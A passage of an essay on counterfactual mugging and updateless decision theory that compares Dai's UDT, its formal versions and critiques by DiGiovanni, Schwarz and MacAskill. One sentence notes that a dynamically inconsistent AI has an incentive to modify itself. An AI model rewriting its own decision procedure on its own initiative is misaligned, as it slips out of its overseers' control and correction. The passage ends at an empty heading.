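# Prior probability as a weight of concern: counterfactual mugging and agents that do not update

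## Counterfactual mugging and two ways to read a prior

Most decision theories, which describe how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, tell the agent to use everything it has learned by the time it acts. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which an agent that follows this advice ends up poorer, on average, than one that sticks to the odds it held beforehand. It raises the questions of what an agent's weights on different possibilities represent and whether evidence should always change them.

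Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes roughly this situation. Omega, a being that never lies and can work out what anyone would do in any situation, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega adds that after heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is someone who would pay the $100 after tails. Should the agent pay, even though paying brings it nothing?

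(The idea may be older. A commenter under the post points to a version by someone named Korff, whose work the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.)

Before the toss, an agent that would pay stands to gain $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. An agent that would refuse gets nothing either way, so its expected gain is $0. After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The agent's aims and the deal are the same at both times, and the only change is that the agent has learned how the coin landed.

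### Closing the easy exits

Commenters on Nesov's post suggested various ordinary benefits of paying and ordinary reasons not to pay, but his wording rules out most of them.

Repetition is the most obvious. If Omega came every week, an agent could pay today to collect when the coin later landed heads, and nobody would find that puzzling. Nesov stipulates that the deal is unique and that the agent will never meet Omega again. One commenter proposed an everyday version that shows why this matters. Only two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. The seller calls while you are out, and your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you. He picks the wrong one and would like his $100 back. One reader answered that you still owe it to him, but someone else pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in a friendship. Another reader noticed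 that the lottery story also lacks the link that the mugging depends on, since Bob might well have given you a winning ticket even if you would not have repaid him for a losing one.

Nor has the agent promised anything. Had it known of the game in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, and then paying $100 would be the cheaper course. In the story the agent first hears of the game when the coin is already down. (Almost everyone agrees that an agent with the chance to commit itself beforehand should take it, so the dispute is about the agent that had no such chance.)

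Another objection is that the agent should doubt Omega. Some commenters raised the stakes until Omega was asking for fifteen murders, and one answered that a person who seems to hear such a request has more probably gone mad. That is sensible in real life, but it does not resolve the problem, in which the agent is confident that Omega is telling the truth. A reply in the thread illustrates that kind of confidence with a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept its word on such deals.

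The last way out of the puzzle relies on physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If Omega's coin were a quantum coin, a copy of the agent in a heads branch would hold $10,000, and paying would be a good way to help that copy. Nesov's postscript makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches. He needs a stipulation this strong because the payoffs are so lopsided that paying breaks even once heads has a weight of 1/101, a little under 1 percent. An agent that cared about real branches in proportion to their size, and thought the coin had come up heads in 2 percent of them, would pay for that reason alone.

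These stipulations do not rule out one objection. A commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent thinks beforehand that it will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × q, so being a payer is better only if q is below about 0.33. Someone replied that in the problem Omega has turned up and No-mega has not, so the agent can ignore No-mega. That reply is a little awkward for anyone who wants to pay, because it drops a possibility based on what the agent has just seen, and dropping the heads possibility in the same way leads the agent to refuse. How much No-mega matters seems to depend on how early the odds are set. For the moment, the analysis uses only the odds of the coin.

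The structure of counterfactual mugging also appears in more ordinary situations that involve no impossible being. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob knows how Alice plays, but he cannot watch her after the draw. He states his probability that the card is High, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. When she draws a Low card, she is tempted to show it, because she then loses nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at 0.5 and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is High, and each High card costs her a dollar. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing a card costs 25. When Alice hides a Low card, she accepts a loss to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn a High one.

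### The term that updating removes

To see exactly where the two verdicts part, it helps to have a few standard terms.

A possible world is a complete way that things could go. The mugging involves two, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. The agent's prior is the set of weights it gives to possible worlds before the observation in question, here 0.5 for each. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, measured here in dollars. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its utilities in each world, each multiplied by that world's weight.

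An action is something the agent does on the spot, such as handing over the $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, including those it never makes. The agent has a choice only after tails, so there are two possible policies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Omega's prediction must be about the policy, because after heads nobody asks the agent for anything, and so the agent performs no action that Omega could reward.

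Under the standard theory, an agent should respond to evidence by updating, which philosophers also call conditionalization. The agent gives zero weight to every world that the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. When the agent sees tails, the weight of heads falls from 0.5 to 0 and the weight of tails rises from 0.5 to 1.

So updating has two parts, and one can apply them one at a time to see which of them turns the verdict round.

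| Weights used in the sum | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | +4,950 | 0 |
| Heads deleted, tails still 0.5 | −50 | 0 |
| Heads deleted, tails rescaled to 1 | −100 | 0 |

Rescaling only doubles a loss that is already there. The deletion of the heads term does all the work.

Deleting such terms normally doesn't change which policy is best. If Omega instead paid $10,000 after heads to everybody, whatever they would have done after tails, then before the toss paying if asked would still be worth $4,950, but refusing would be worth $5,000. After tails, paying would be worth −$100 and refusing $0, so refusing would be better both before the toss and after tails. The heads term would be the same for both policies, so deleting it could not change their ranking. A problem is separable if the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does after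 the observation it makes in that world. Most choices people face are separable, such as whether to carry an umbrella when the forecast is for rain. The mugging is not separable, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent does after tails.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes the standard justification for updating in economics, a theorem that an agent's preferences before and after a signal are dynamically consistent if and only if the agent can be represented as a Bayesian updater with some view of how the signals arise. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that the agent still wants to carry out its plan for a given signal once that signal has come in. The condition compares plans that differ only in what follows that one signal. "Pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" differ in what follows heads as well as tails, so the theorem does not settle the choice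 between them. Both before and after the toss, an updating agent would prefer to keep the $100 on tails and collect the $10,000 on heads, but Omega's prediction makes that plan unavailable.

The two best-known decision theories both include updating, at least in their usual forms. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write each as a formula for the expected utility of an action given what the agent has observed, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they are evidence for. Under CDT the agent refuses to pay, because paying after tails only causes it to lose $100. Under EDT it also refuses, because it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying cannot be evidence that it will receive $10,000.

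Neither theory would recommend paying if the agent only switched from choosing between actions to choosing between policies. If the agent has already set the probability of heads to zero, the policy "pay if asked" scores −100, the same as the action of paying. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that, to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning that choice on what it has observed.

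*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) defines two kinds of agent for the evidential case. An updating agent takes the action with the best expected utility under its weights after updating. An updateless agent picks the policy with the best expected utility under its prior and follows it. The updateless approach goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), whose proposal came to be called updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai writes the mugging as a sum of two terms (with heads and tails swapped), and his procedure has no step that sets the weight of a world to zero.

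An updateless agent still has to notice that the coin landed tails to know which action to perform, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. But seeing tails does not change the weights the agent uses to judge the policy.

### A belief, or a measure of concern

After tails, then, the updateless agent is still multiplying $10,000 by 0.5. What is that 0.5?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) describes the difficulty well. Someone who has only heard about the problem can justifiably assign 0.5 to each outcome, because the coin is fair and, for all they know, either outcome could occur. This probably explains some of the appeal of paying, since everyone who reads the story is in that position. But the agent in front of Omega knows how the coin landed, so it can no longer justify a probability of 0.5 for heads by its own ignorance.

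On the usual reading, the 0.5 on heads is a degree of belief, the agent's confidence before the toss that the coin will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes degrees of belief, or credences, as the strengths with which a person believes things, and much of the field it surveys concerns how they should change with evidence. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent's confidence in heads is zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds anything to the sum. DiGiovanni says that the world in which the coin fell the other way "simply doesn't exist", and on this reading there seems to be nothing more to say about it.

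On the other reading, the 0.5 is a weight of concern, which measures how much the agent cares about what happens in the heads world. When the agent sees tails, it learns which world it is in, but that does not obviously make what happens in the heads world matter less. If the agent still cares about that world, it has a reason to keep counting the $10,000 even though it is certain the coin landed tails.

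The arithmetic does not favour either reading. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai points out that standard decision theory ends up multiplying probabilities by utilities, and 0.5 × 10,000 is 5,000 whether the 0.5 stands for how likely a world is or for how much it matters. He lists four things that the weights on possible worlds could be:

- beliefs about which world is real, if only one is;
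- beliefs about which world one is in, if all of them are real;
- degrees of reality, if some worlds are more real than others;
- amounts of concern, again with all the worlds real.

He leans towards reading the prior as a measure of concern, mainly because an arbitrary starting point seems more acceptable in values than in beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, the two kinds of belief are nearly equivalent, since an agent that has seen tails knows both that the coin landed tails and that it is in a world where this happened. Reading the prior as degrees of reality doesn't settle whether an agent cares about a heads world, because that world could be exactly as real as before and the agent could still be indifferent to it.

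Dai states the caring reading with the assumption that all possible worlds are real. On that assumption, caring about the heads world is like caring about a distant country, since both exist elsewhere. Nesov's postscript rules out the most familiar way for the heads world to exist elsewhere, as another branch of quantum mechanics. Someone who also thinks that merely possible worlds are not real in any sense would have to care about a payment that nobody, anywhere, ever receives. Perhaps people can care about such things, but doing so is a stranger attitude than the phrase "how much I care about each world" suggests.

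An agent's concern can change when evidence arrives. An agent could treat its prior entirely as a measure of concern and still care only about worlds that fit what it has seen so far. After seeing tails, it would stop caring about heads and keep its $100, just as the believer does. So reading the 0.5 as a weight of concern allows the heads term to stay in the agent's sum after it sees tails, but doesn't guarantee that it will. What else must be true of the agent for the term to stay?

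## The case for concern that evidence does not change

The heads term stays only if the agent's preferences cover all the worlds it began with and do not depend on which one it turns out to be in. Wei Dai designed such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He arrived at the design by thinking about how to program an AI, and only later asked what its weights meant.

### A decision as the output of a program

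Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and everything it perceives. It must return an output string, Y, and that output is its decision. (It would be no help to run S and see what comes out, because the question is what S ought to be.)

Suppose S returns Y when it receives X, though it could have returned Z. Any program that runs S as a subroutine on X then gets Y and continues from there. The choice also affects programs that never run S. If another piece of code always gives the same output as S, it too returns Y for X. Dai calls such effects logical consequences. Omega can work out what an agent would do, so it must be carrying out a computation whose result matches that of S, even if it has never run S.

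Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe is can list the candidates, P1, P2 and so on. Each has an execution history (E1, E2 and so on), which is everything that happens as the program runs. The agent's preferences are a utility function over whole lists of histories, U(E1, E2, …), which assigns a value to P1 running one way while P2 runs another.

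The next step matters most for the caring reading. If the agent's preferences about what happens in each program are independent of what happens in the others, Dai remarks, then a weight for each program and a utility function for each program are enough to represent them. In symbols:

U(E1, E2, …) = pr(P1) × u1(E1) + pr(P2) × u2(E2) + …

Here pr(P1) is the weight of program P1, and u1(E1) is how good the agent considers the history E1. Not all preferences fit this form. Someone might want a certain poem to survive in at least one world but not care how many. To that person, saving the poem in P2 matters only if it is lost in P1, so no fixed weights can represent this preference. Dai's general function U can represent it, but counterfactual mugging doesn't require that generality.

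A decision problem can be inseparable even when the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the other. In the mugging, the agent values $10,000 in the heads world the same whatever happens in the tails world, but what it does after tails determines whether it gets that money.

In standard expected utility theory, the weights in the same sum are beliefs. They count as beliefs mostly because evidence changes them but not the utilities. For Dai's agent, the whole sum is the utility function, and evidence changes neither the weights nor the utilities. An agent that doubled pr(P1) and halved every value of u1 would rank all lists of histories as before. The weights are therefore as much a part of what the agent wants as the utilities are.

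The agent still needs beliefs about how the programs would run if it returned Y, since finding out may take more computation than it can manage. Dai gives it a subroutine, which he calls a mathematical intuition, that assigns a probability to each list of histories for each output the agent might return. He leaves open how this subroutine would work. For each output, the agent multiplies the probability of each list by the value U gives that list, and adds up the results. It then returns the output with the highest total. These probabilities are about how particular computations come out, and none of them is a probability that P1, rather than P2, is the real world.

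### What seeing tails does

After receiving input X, the agent may notice that some program never calls S with X and has no logical connection to what S would return for X. That program's term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore it without setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others.

Dai checks this on a case where updating plainly gives the right answers. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out one at a time. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, and under this rule an agent does best on average by stating the true frequency. The ten balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, and the agent gives all of them equal weight throughout. After one red ball, its next statement affects its score only in the 1,814,400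 orders that begin with red. Of these, 806,400 have a second red ball, so the best thing to state is 4/9. An updating agent would state the same number, although Dai's agent has not reduced the weight of any order. (One can prove that the two kinds of agent agree in a wide class of problems.)

Counterfactual mugging has a different result because of Omega. Dai writes it as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With heads and tails assigned as before, the tails program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". The heads program never calls S with "tails", but it contains Omega's predictor, which computes what S would return for "tails" and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay".

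| What S returns for "tails" | Balance in the tails program | Balance in the heads program | Sum with weights of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The difference is still $4,950, as it was before the toss. The heads term doesn't cancel, because it differs between the two outputs.

Omega need not be infallible. Dai requires only that returning "pay" make the predictor more likely, by enough, to answer "pay". If paying raises that chance by d, it gains 0.5 × 10,000 × d on heads and costs 0.5 × 100 on tails, so with these payoffs it is worthwhile whenever d is above 1 percentage point.

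An agent that stopped caring about the heads world after seeing tails would need a utility function that changed with X. Dai's U can't change in this way because it takes only histories. Dai assumes this form, and nobody has shown at this point that a rational agent's preferences must have it.

### Why the weights might be concern

In August 2009, Dai still called the weights a probability distribution. Four months later, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considered four interpretations of them and found something arbitrary in each.

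If only one possible world is real, it seems arbitrary which one is. We would also be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds contain no life. And we know nothing about whatever process made one world real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights. If all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in, we have no reason to favour any world before we observe anything. Yet the weights can't all be equal, presumably because equal weights on infinitely many worlds could not sum to one. If some worlds are more real than others, it again seems arbitrary which ones are, and we know nothing about whatever process made them so.

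Concern is arbitrary as well. Dai thinks this may be less of a problem, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. His gloomier view is that treating prior probability as a weight of concern adds another hard problem to the pile of problems about values, "where it may never be solved".

The underlying argument is that a prior from before any observation ought to represent total ignorance, but Dai sees no way to write one down without putting information into it. For example, a universal distribution treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) fed with random bits. There are many such machines and they give different weights, so anyone who looked at the distribution could tell which machine its author had picked. Dai doesn't think we can settle where that information came from by pointing to evolution,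 which built some knowledge of the world into our genes. He argues that we can trust evolution only so far as it resembles a Bayesian learner, and we would then have to explain where the information in evolution's own starting prior came from.

So he leans towards interpreting prior probability as a measure of concern, because arbitrariness is easiest to accept on that interpretation. That alone gives an agent no reason to pay Omega. Dai's reasons for still counting worlds that the evidence rules out came from counterfactual mugging and similar problems, and he says only that the concern interpretation fits well with them.

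A reader objected that this interpretation makes reality a matter of taste. If nothing settles which worlds deserve weight, people could put all of it on worlds where everything turns out wonderfully. Dai answered that the starting weights are a matter for moral philosophy, as the choice of a utility function already is, and that a person who cares about many worlds has no reason to adopt weights that ignore most of them. He compared choosing such weights to giving every outcome infinite utility, which people could also do but don't. He suggested that if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, and you carried on much as before instead of putting all your money into lottery tickets, then you already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about lucky ones.

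The reader agreed that this was a good point but said wishing had never worked when he tried it, which he took as evidence about the world he was in. The test shows that the caring reading needn't lead to wild behaviour, but not that concern keeps people from buying the tickets, because someone who simply believes the tickets will lose wouldn't buy them either.

In his August post, Dai suggests a way to keep the caring reading without assuming that all possible worlds are real. He proposes the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level 4" multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, as the default setting for a general decision theory. He argues that we can't rule it out, and that we might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case we would care how they turn out even if they didn't exist physically. The second reason answers the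 worry about payments that nobody ever receives, but only for people who have such preferences, and it is hard to say how many do.

### From single outputs to whole policies

The design described so far is now called UDT 1.0. It considers one input at a time and chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai found a flaw in this in 2010. *Updateless Decision Theory* (LessWrong, 2025), an encyclopedia entry on the forum where he published his proposal, illustrates the flaw with a game. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

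Asking for $20 every time is best, but a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to do so. If the coin lands heads, the agent must estimate what it would have chosen on tails to compare its two options. Suppose it thinks it would have asked for $20 on tails with probability r, regardless of what it chooses now. Then asking for $20 is worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10 × (1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 when r is below a third. On tails it reasons the same way and also asks for $10, so its low estimate of r is correct.

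An agent that believed its two choices had to match would ask for $20. Dai at first assumed that logical links between an agent's outputs would handle every such case. He changed his mind because of an example in which two copies of an agent receive different inputs and win only if they return different outputs. Knowing that the other copy runs the same code is of little use to either one.

In his fix, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the best of all the policies it could follow before considering its input, then looks up what that policy prescribes for that input. In the coin game, "$20 on both" earns $20, "$10 on both" earns $10 and either mixture earns nothing, so the agent always asks for $20. In the mugging, the two versions give the same answer because the agent has a choice on only one input.

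McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. Let E stand for a whole list of histories, one for each program. In UDT 1.0, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For a given input X and each output Y, the agent computes

EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all lists E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

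and returns the Y for which this is highest. In UDT 1.1, f is a function that assigns an output to every input (a policy, in the terms used so far), and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The agent computes

EU(f) = the sum, over all lists E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

finds the best function, f*, and on receiving X returns f*(X).

These formulas show how little the observation does. In UDT 1.0, X appears inside M only as part of a supposition ("if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X"), and M does not use the arrival of X as evidence. In UDT 1.1, X plays no part until the agent has finished choosing. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

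Neither formula has a separate prior. M represents the agent's uncertainty about how the programs run, and the weights on the programs have to be inside U. The formalism specifies exactly what an updateless agent should do with M, its mathematical intuition, but not how to get one.

### Reasons to be such an agent

One defence starts from a view of persons and time. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) represents the mugging as a game tree with a special kind of node for beings like Omega, "telepathic robots" whose moves depend on the player's strategy even if the player has not yet acted on it. AlephNeil traces the updateless rule to the view that there is no objective present moment, no self that persists through time, and no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically. The view also holds that every outcome of a random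 event occurs in some parallel universe.

For someone who accepts all this, Omega's computation of your answer counts as you giving it. The mugging is then equivalent to a game in which you actually choose after both heads and tails, without knowing which way the coin landed. Saying "pay" brings you $10,000 if it landed heads and costs you $100 if it landed tails, and almost anybody would say it. But this argument needs a lot of metaphysics, and Nesov specified a deterministic coin to keep parallel outcomes out of the problem.

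An agent might also pay because it is unsure whether it is the real agent or the one in Omega's simulation. The *Updateless Decision Theory* entry notes that such an agent can pay under CDT or EDT. An updateless agent, however, would pay even if it were certain that it was outside any simulation.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) says that learning you are in the tails universe changes nothing "because the theory is 'updateless'". That describes the theory correctly, but it won't persuade someone who has just seen tails and is wondering whether to follow the theory.

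Defenders of the position rely most on an argument that requires no view about selves or parallel worlds. In *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010), McAllister imagines that you are building an agent and will receive whatever it earns. You know that Omega might one day appear with its coin. However likely that is, your expected earnings are higher if you program the agent to pay.

The same reasoning applies when an agent judges its own design. If designs differ only in what they return for each input, any rival design amounts to some policy g, and EU(g) can't be higher than EU(f*) because f* maximizes EU. EU does not depend on any input, so the agent gets the same result whether it compares designs before the toss, after heads or after tails. Going by its prior, it never wishes that its builder had made it differently.

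Before the toss, an updating agent wants its later self to pay if it loses, but after losing it refuses. The LessWrong entry compares this dynamic inconsistency to wanting at night to get up early and then hitting snooze in the morning. It adds that an AI with this trait has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. An updateless agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never thought of.

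The entry also applies the idea to threats, where it looks less benign. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will track him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small anyway. Carrying out the threat would only cost her more, so under CDT she should let it go, but people known to let thefts go may get robbed more often. Suppose a theft costs Alice $50 and revenge costs her another $500. If Bob would steal from a vengeful Alice with probability 2 percent and from a forgiving one with probability 50 percent, being vengeful costs her $11 on average and being forgiving costs her $25. An updateless Alice who has been robbed therefore spends $500 to avenge a $50 theft, for the sake of the much likelier worlds in which the threat deterred Bob.

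Each kind of agent can approve of itself by some standard, since even an updating agent is glad, after seeing tails, that it updates. But only the updating agent disapproves beforehand of what it will later do. This is an advantage of the updateless agent for anyone choosing an agent in advance. Whether it should persuade someone already facing Omega depends on why the earlier standard should still count.

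### Dai's doubts

Dai noticed early that the best agent to build might not be an updateless one. In a comment under his 2009 post, he imagined Omega asking two people to design an AI each. The AIs will face problems like the mugging and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, without seeing each other's code. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai didn't think it irrational for the two people to defect if they played the game themselves. If he was right, they should program their AIs to defect too, even if this meant adding an exception to an updateless algorithm.

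Dai disliked exceptions, so he tried a rule that had none, "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would work out which output its creator would have written down for each input, given unlimited time. An agent following this rule pays Omega and defects in the dilemma. Dai thought the rule seemed reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that followed it would not want to replace it, but he did not know how it related to the updateless algorithm. Another commenter named it "pass the buck" decision theory.

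The difficulty remained fourteen years later, when Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track", and listed seven problems that he believed nobody had definitively solved. He explained in a comment that UDT had looked like a clear advance in the early days because it dealt with several puzzles at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

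One of the seven involves a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents. They are paired at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell which agents are which. The UDT agents cooperate because their opponents probably reason as they do. The CDT agents defect and do better. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If nine in ten opponents are UDT agents, a UDT agent averages 2.7 and a CDT agent 4.6.

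One commenter did not think this was a big problem for UDT, because it is always an advantage if others wrongly believe that your choices are correlated with theirs. Dai was concerned that a CDT agent in this population does not want to become more like a UDT agent, seemingly for good reason. An updateless agent's approval of its own design then gives the CDT agent no reason to adopt it. Another commenter argued that later technical work supported the intuition behind UDT, if not any existing version of it. Dai replied that he was reluctant to greatly lower his probability that UDT had been a wrong turn, because promising approaches to philosophical questions so often run into new problems.

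Several other items on his list concern parts of the 2009 design that he had either marked as unfinished or taken for granted. The theory needs an account of what would follow if S returned something other than what it does return, and Dai still had no satisfactory one. It also assumes that the agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. People don't have these, so it is unclear how they should reason about links between their choices and those of others.

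The problem that Dai listed first bears most directly on the weights. Some human values are indexical, meaning that they depend on who, where or when the person is. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both resulting people, and want one copy to give up $1 so that the other receives $10. Once the copies exist, each may care only about itself, and the one asked for the dollar keeps it. Such values are not reflectively consistent. Dai writes that UDT avoids the problem by implicitly assuming that the agent has no indexical values, because its utility function cannot express them. But people do seem to have them. If a person sees tails and from then on cares only about the tails world because they live in it, Dai's U can't represent their values.

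## The case for acting on what one now knows

Someone who has seen tails and cares only about the world they live in may not be making a mistake by refusing to pay. They can agree that being disposed to pay had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but deny that this gives them a reason to hand over $100 now.

### What is still open to the agent

In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni emphasizes the word "available". Committing to pay is available only to an agent that hears of the game before the toss. After tails, an agent can only pay $100 or keep it. DiGiovanni thinks it should ask how likely the actual world is to be a heads or tails world, and what influence its choice has there, including non-causal influence. Here the world is certainly a tails world, and the choice affects only the $100.

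He doesn't claim to refute someone who takes it as a basic premise that a decision should be best according to the prior. But he can't see why an agent should decide as if it were still in a position it has left.

When Dai asked him in the comments what he thought probabilities were, DiGiovanni chose the first reading on Dai's list, on which only one world is real and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. He accepts that it is a mystery why the world is as it is, but he doesn't think our confusion about this can show that other worlds exist. Forming a belief also doesn't seem to him like deciding how much to care about something. Dai's case for the caring reading depended on arbitrariness being easier to accept in values than in beliefs. DiGiovanni's answer weakens that case, because someone who can accept that a fact about the world is arbitrary has no need to treat it as a matter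 of preference.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) makes a similar argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report for a philosophy journal. The paper he reviewed, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one output or another, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Schwarz imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows that nothing similar will ever happen to them again. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

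Schwarz argues that whether payers or refusers do better depends on how one measures success. If 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and the coin lands heads for half of each group, the payers gain $4,950,000 in total and the refusers get nothing. But among the people whom Omega asks for money, the 500 payers lose $100 each and the 500 refusers lose nothing. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, which makes the second comparison the relevant one. He admits that he can't prove his test is better. A defender of paying will object that it leaves out the people who gain from the policy.

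Schwarz also points out that an engineer can make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about, without changing its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer than submit. Likewise, an updating Alice would avenge the $50 theft if she valued revenge at more than $500. An engineer could also get an updating agent to pay Omega by making it care about honouring bets it would have made, so that doing so was worth more than $100 to it. The agent would then give heads zero weight and pay after tails purely because of something it values in the tails world.

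A symmetric version of the mugging is harder for defenders of updating. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who always refuse get nothing, so the payers end up richer in the actual world. A CDT agent still refuses, because paying now doesn't cause it to be someone who would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An EDT agent can pay without caring about the other outcome, provided it takes its present choice as good evidence of what it would have done there. That isn't guaranteed, because the agent would have seen the coin land differently.

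### Certain losses

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (Will MacAskill, 2019) turns the thought behind Schwarz's example into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each option would bring should take the option with the highest utility. After tails, the agent is certain of both, so by this principle it should keep its $100.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, which will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes Left. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would choose Right. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so it will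 never deal with another predictor. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left.

The prior explains this recommendation. An agent disposed to take Left even when it sees the bomb will find a bomb there only if the predictor errs. Otherwise it saves $100. So by the prior, the policy is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing about 10²⁶ dollars. But an agent that sees the bomb knows it is in the one case where the policy fails.

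One commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an updateless agent can follow the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is one", and so takes Right when it sees the bomb. The case is therefore a problem for updateless theories only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Bomb persuades people mainly because its verdict seems so obviously wrong, and Schwarz's $1 blackmail case works the same way. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni criticises this style of argument, which starts from "I should choose this action" and uses that verdict to justify a claim about how to make decisions. If he is right, neither case adds much to the argument about what is available, and neither does the feeling that people who refuse to pay Omega have missed out.

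### Judging acts and judging policies

Perhaps the two sides needn't disagree. Someone can think that refusing to pay is the best act now and also that a policy of paying was the best one to have, because these are answers to different questions.

MacAskill develops this with a distinction from moral philosophy between assessing acts and assessing characters, rules or dispositions. He also separates the standard for success from the method one should use to meet it. Chess players win by checkmating the other king, but they do better by following rules of thumb, such as valuing rooks above bishops. MacAskill suggests that we assess everything by expected utility, including both acts and the kinds of people who perform them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other players can tell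 who would cooperate. He doesn't think this makes any single thing both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different things.

In the mugging, his view implies that before the toss it is best to be disposed to pay, but that after tails it is best to refuse. The $4,950 is the expected gain from having that disposition, so it gives no reason to pay once the coin has landed tails.

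MacAskill adds that the best disposition depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that their daughter followed some other theory. He concludes that an argument about the best procedure to run doesn't show that CDT's evaluation of acts is wrong.

He also considers a more exact measure, which Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, had suggested in a comment on a draft. On this measure, a theory does well if it scores highly by the prior for the problem at hand. MacAskill objects that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches, but who has since learned that they prefer hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski replied under the published critique that this confuses an action with a policy. If the prior gives a 60 percent chance of preferring avocado, always choosing avocado suits the person 60 percent of the time, while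 choosing whichever they turn out to prefer suits them every time, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too. The measure conflicts with updating only in problems that aren't separable, such as the mugging.

### Putting an agent into the problem

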